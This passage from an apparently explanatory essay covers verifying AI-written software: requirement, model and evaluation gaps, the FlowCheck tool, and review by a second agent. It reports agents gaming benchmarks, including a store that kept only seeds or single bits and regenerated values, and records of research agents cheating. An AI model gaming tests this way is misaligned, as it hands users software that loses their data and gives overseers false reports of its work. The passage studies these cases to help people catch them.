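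After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. This surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found that the store had stopped saving the values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed, using a fixed rule. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The recalculated values matched the originals exactly, but the store would have lost real users' data, which wouldn't follow the rule.

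Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden random content in the test values and changing it on every run. They also recommend checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data survives. The invoice page needs a similar check because the prototype kept its data in the browser. A tester can pay an invoice on a laptop, then see whether it appears as paid on a phone.

In another case, the keys in the test data happened to be closely packed whole numbers, and the agent built a store that worked only for such keys. Liu and colleagues note that this design would be legitimate if the real keys had that property, but that the specification should then include it. Likewise, a fixed dollar sign is fine for a firm that bills only in dollars.

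These agents were under pressure for as many as 50 rounds to find anything that increased speed. An agent that builds an invoice page once has much less reason to look for shortcuts, but it could still accidentally rely on a pattern in its test data.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group that includes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, uses the database to illustrate two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values users give it, because that seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use ("model" here means a description of the software's surroundings, not an AI model). In this case, the tests used predictable values, unlike those that real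 users store.

Narrowing one gap doesn't necessarily narrow the other. Writing down the storage requirement would have left the test values just as predictable, and unpredictable values wouldn't have added the requirement to the specification. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which the tests fail to enforce a requirement that somebody did write down. The invoice page could have all three:

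| Gap | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The note doesn't mention customers who click Pay twice, and the page charges them twice | Add a rule to the note, test it, and fix the page |
| Model gap | The simulated payment company always replies at once, but a real bank can take a day | Make the simulation reply late, and fix the page if it fails |
| Evaluation gap | The note requires ¥5,000, but no test includes yen, and the page shows ¥50.00 | Add a yen test and fix the page |

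If the firm repaired only the page each time, the next agent to work on it would inherit the same incomplete note and tests.

The database agent exploited a missing requirement, whereas an agent that builds a dollars-only page from three sample invoices has added a requirement that nobody had. Krentsel and colleagues count invented requirements as hallucination. Tests will catch an invented requirement only if they aren't based on the same assumption.

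Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed for software used in an open, changing world. People can't state everything they want in advance, and any description of real conditions leaves something out. Even a mathematical proof that the code meets its written requirements doesn't show that those requirements were right. Krentsel and colleagues present no measurements of their own, but their argument seems right for a page that depends on banks and customers. It is also a good reason to open the page to a small group of customers first, watch for failed payments, and keep a way to switch back.

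### FlowCheck and the faults that users can see

Someone who can't program may know exactly what a button should do but be unable to write a test for it. *FlowCheck*, a tool from Columbia University's DAPLab, lets them state the expected behavior by clicking on the page.

The researchers began by studying what goes wrong. They used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable to make the same four applications: a speaker scheduler, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. With each system, they generated a first version, added a feature, reorganized the application, and changed a feature. They wrote down the behavior they expected beforehand and checked every version by hand. Every system and every application had at least one of the 23 failures they found, which they sorted into five kinds:

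| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The display isn't connected to the right data | Clicking a small picture opened a different one |
| A later request removes an earlier rule | Once a time slot could hold several speakers, a speaker could occupy several slots |
| The page offers something it doesn't do | Dropping a task card on the archive area did nothing |
| A change breaks a working feature | Cards stopped showing their status after a redesign |
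| The application doesn't save data properly | After a reload, saved favorites referred to different pictures |

Of the 23 failures, 11 involved a missing or incorrect link between a user's action and its visible effect. A Pay button that always succeeds has the same problem, although these applications came from written requests rather than prototypes.

To state such a link in FlowCheck, the user completes the sentence "When I take [action], these update: [component]" by clicking first on a button and then on the parts of the page that should change. The user can combine several effects, rule one out, or require that a change survive a reload. FlowCheck turns each statement into a formula. For a discount code in a shop, it might be:

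P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

A stands for the user's action, w for writing to part of the page, and r for reading from it. The formula means that whenever the user clicks Apply, the page must update the total using the code in the promo box. The current tool handles only two values of P, 1 for "always" and 0 for "never", although P looks like a probability.

FlowCheck then traces the paths the code could take after the click, without running the code. In the researchers' example, the page displayed "Discount applied!" but left the total unchanged. FlowCheck rejects that code because it finds a path on which nothing updates the total.

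On the invoice page, the product manager could require that clicking Pay update the invoice's status from the payment company's reply. A button that always displayed "Paid" should fail this check, because the word wouldn't come from that reply. But FlowCheck doesn't check the arithmetic applied to a value, so it could accept ¥50.00 for an invoice of 5,000 yen as long as the figure came from the right record.

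To evaluate FlowCheck, the researchers had Claude Code build four applications modeled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They listed 14 to 21 expected behaviors for each and had an agent introduce 30 subtle faults across the four. FlowCheck caught all 30 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 with the most detailed prompt. The models were good at spotting a wrong value in one place, but they often missed faults that occurred on only one path through the code or involved two separate parts of it.

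This comparison favors FlowCheck because it had the exact statements that the faults violated. The models had at most a list of features and edge cases, and only one attempt with each prompt. The perfect score shows that the tool checks statements correctly, but not that users will think of the right ones. A product manager who never thought about currencies, for example, wouldn't write a statement about them. The researchers haven't yet tested FlowCheck with users. It also can't fully check applications built with React or Vue, frameworks that build the page while it runs.

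AI models can write the statements too. On the Amazon-like application, which had seven faults, this raised the number of faults found from 5 to 6 for Claude, from 3 to 5 for DeepSeek, and from 3 to 4 for Gemini. Between 34 and 44 percent of Claude's statements were valid. Most of the invalid ones made sense but contained mistakes such as a wrong name or symbol.

### Review by a second agent

The agent that built the page can run the six checks before it finishes. Anthropic reports that asking Claude to verify its work against stated criteria catches errors reliably, except that Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work well and may overdo it if asked. The criteria probably matter, since a request to review the changes without any criteria barely helped in Deng and colleagues' experiment. But an agent that believes dollars are required will check that the page shows dollars instead of flagging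 them as a leftover from the prototype.

A second agent starts without the first agent's conversation in its context. It hasn't read the first agent's reasons for the assumption about dollars or spent hours building on it. Liu and colleagues had separate agents plan and write their databases for a similar reason. When one agent did both, its context filled up with the code it had been editing, and it tended to propose small changes to that code instead of rethinking the design.

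A second agent can also write tests that the first never saw. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), Claude wrote tests for 41 recent programming-contest problems to catch wrong programs that had passed all the published sample tests. It caught 95.2 percent of the wrong programs in the comparison, while the strongest other method caught 80.9 percent. These figures are useful for ranking the methods but aren't absolute success rates. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote whole test suites from specifications, and even the best did only moderately well, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 55.5 percent on the main measure and GPT-6 Astra 50.1 percent.

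A second agent with a fresh context doesn't help much if it works from the same incomplete material. Krentsel and colleagues argue that such reviewers may examine the code more thoroughly but provide no new evidence about what people want. Lorica (2026) likewise warns in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that a second agent can share the first one's misunderstanding.

A reviewer who has only the finished page and the prototype will pass a page with dollar signs, because it matches the prototype. If the page correctly shows euros to a customer in Berlin, the reviewer may report them as a fault and the first agent may change them to dollars, leaving the page worse than if no one had reviewed it.

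Reviewers can also find a real fault and explain it away. One of the faults that researchers planted in the FlowCheck evaluation was a limit of 99 items that applied to one product but not to others. One model noticed the difference and decided that it was "likely intentional". A reviewer could easily excuse the dollar signs in the same way, since they are in the prototype.

The second agent should therefore have the handoff note, the billing code, records that the first agent hasn't seen, and a working copy of the page. The request might read:

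> Check this page against the attached note. The prototype is only an illustration, so don't report a difference from it unless the note requires a match. Look in the billing code for rules that the page ignores. Run the page with the attached records, turn off the outside services one at a time, and try refused cards and wrong passwords. Give the steps to reproduce each problem. Report anything that looks wrong, even if it might be intentional. Don't change any files.

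Running the page matters because reading the code can miss a lot. Liu and colleagues used an auditor agent that regularly read the code, looked for shortcuts, and wrote new tests to block them. They list nine shortcuts and errors from their runs, two of which the auditor couldn't find by reading. One was a key-value store that kept a single bit per key and made up the values. The other was a timing fault that affected 3 of 675 million reads. Ten reviews of the code missed it, but a test on the running store caught it.

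Reading the record of the agent's work can be just as difficult. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 records of research agents that cheated. The researchers had inserted the cheating in most of these records. The median record had 264 commands, and typically only one of them was cheating.

Some of the reviewer's findings will be questions for the firm. For example, the second agent can find that the billing code supports a currency that the page ignores, but someone at the firm has to decide whether customers should be able to pay in it.
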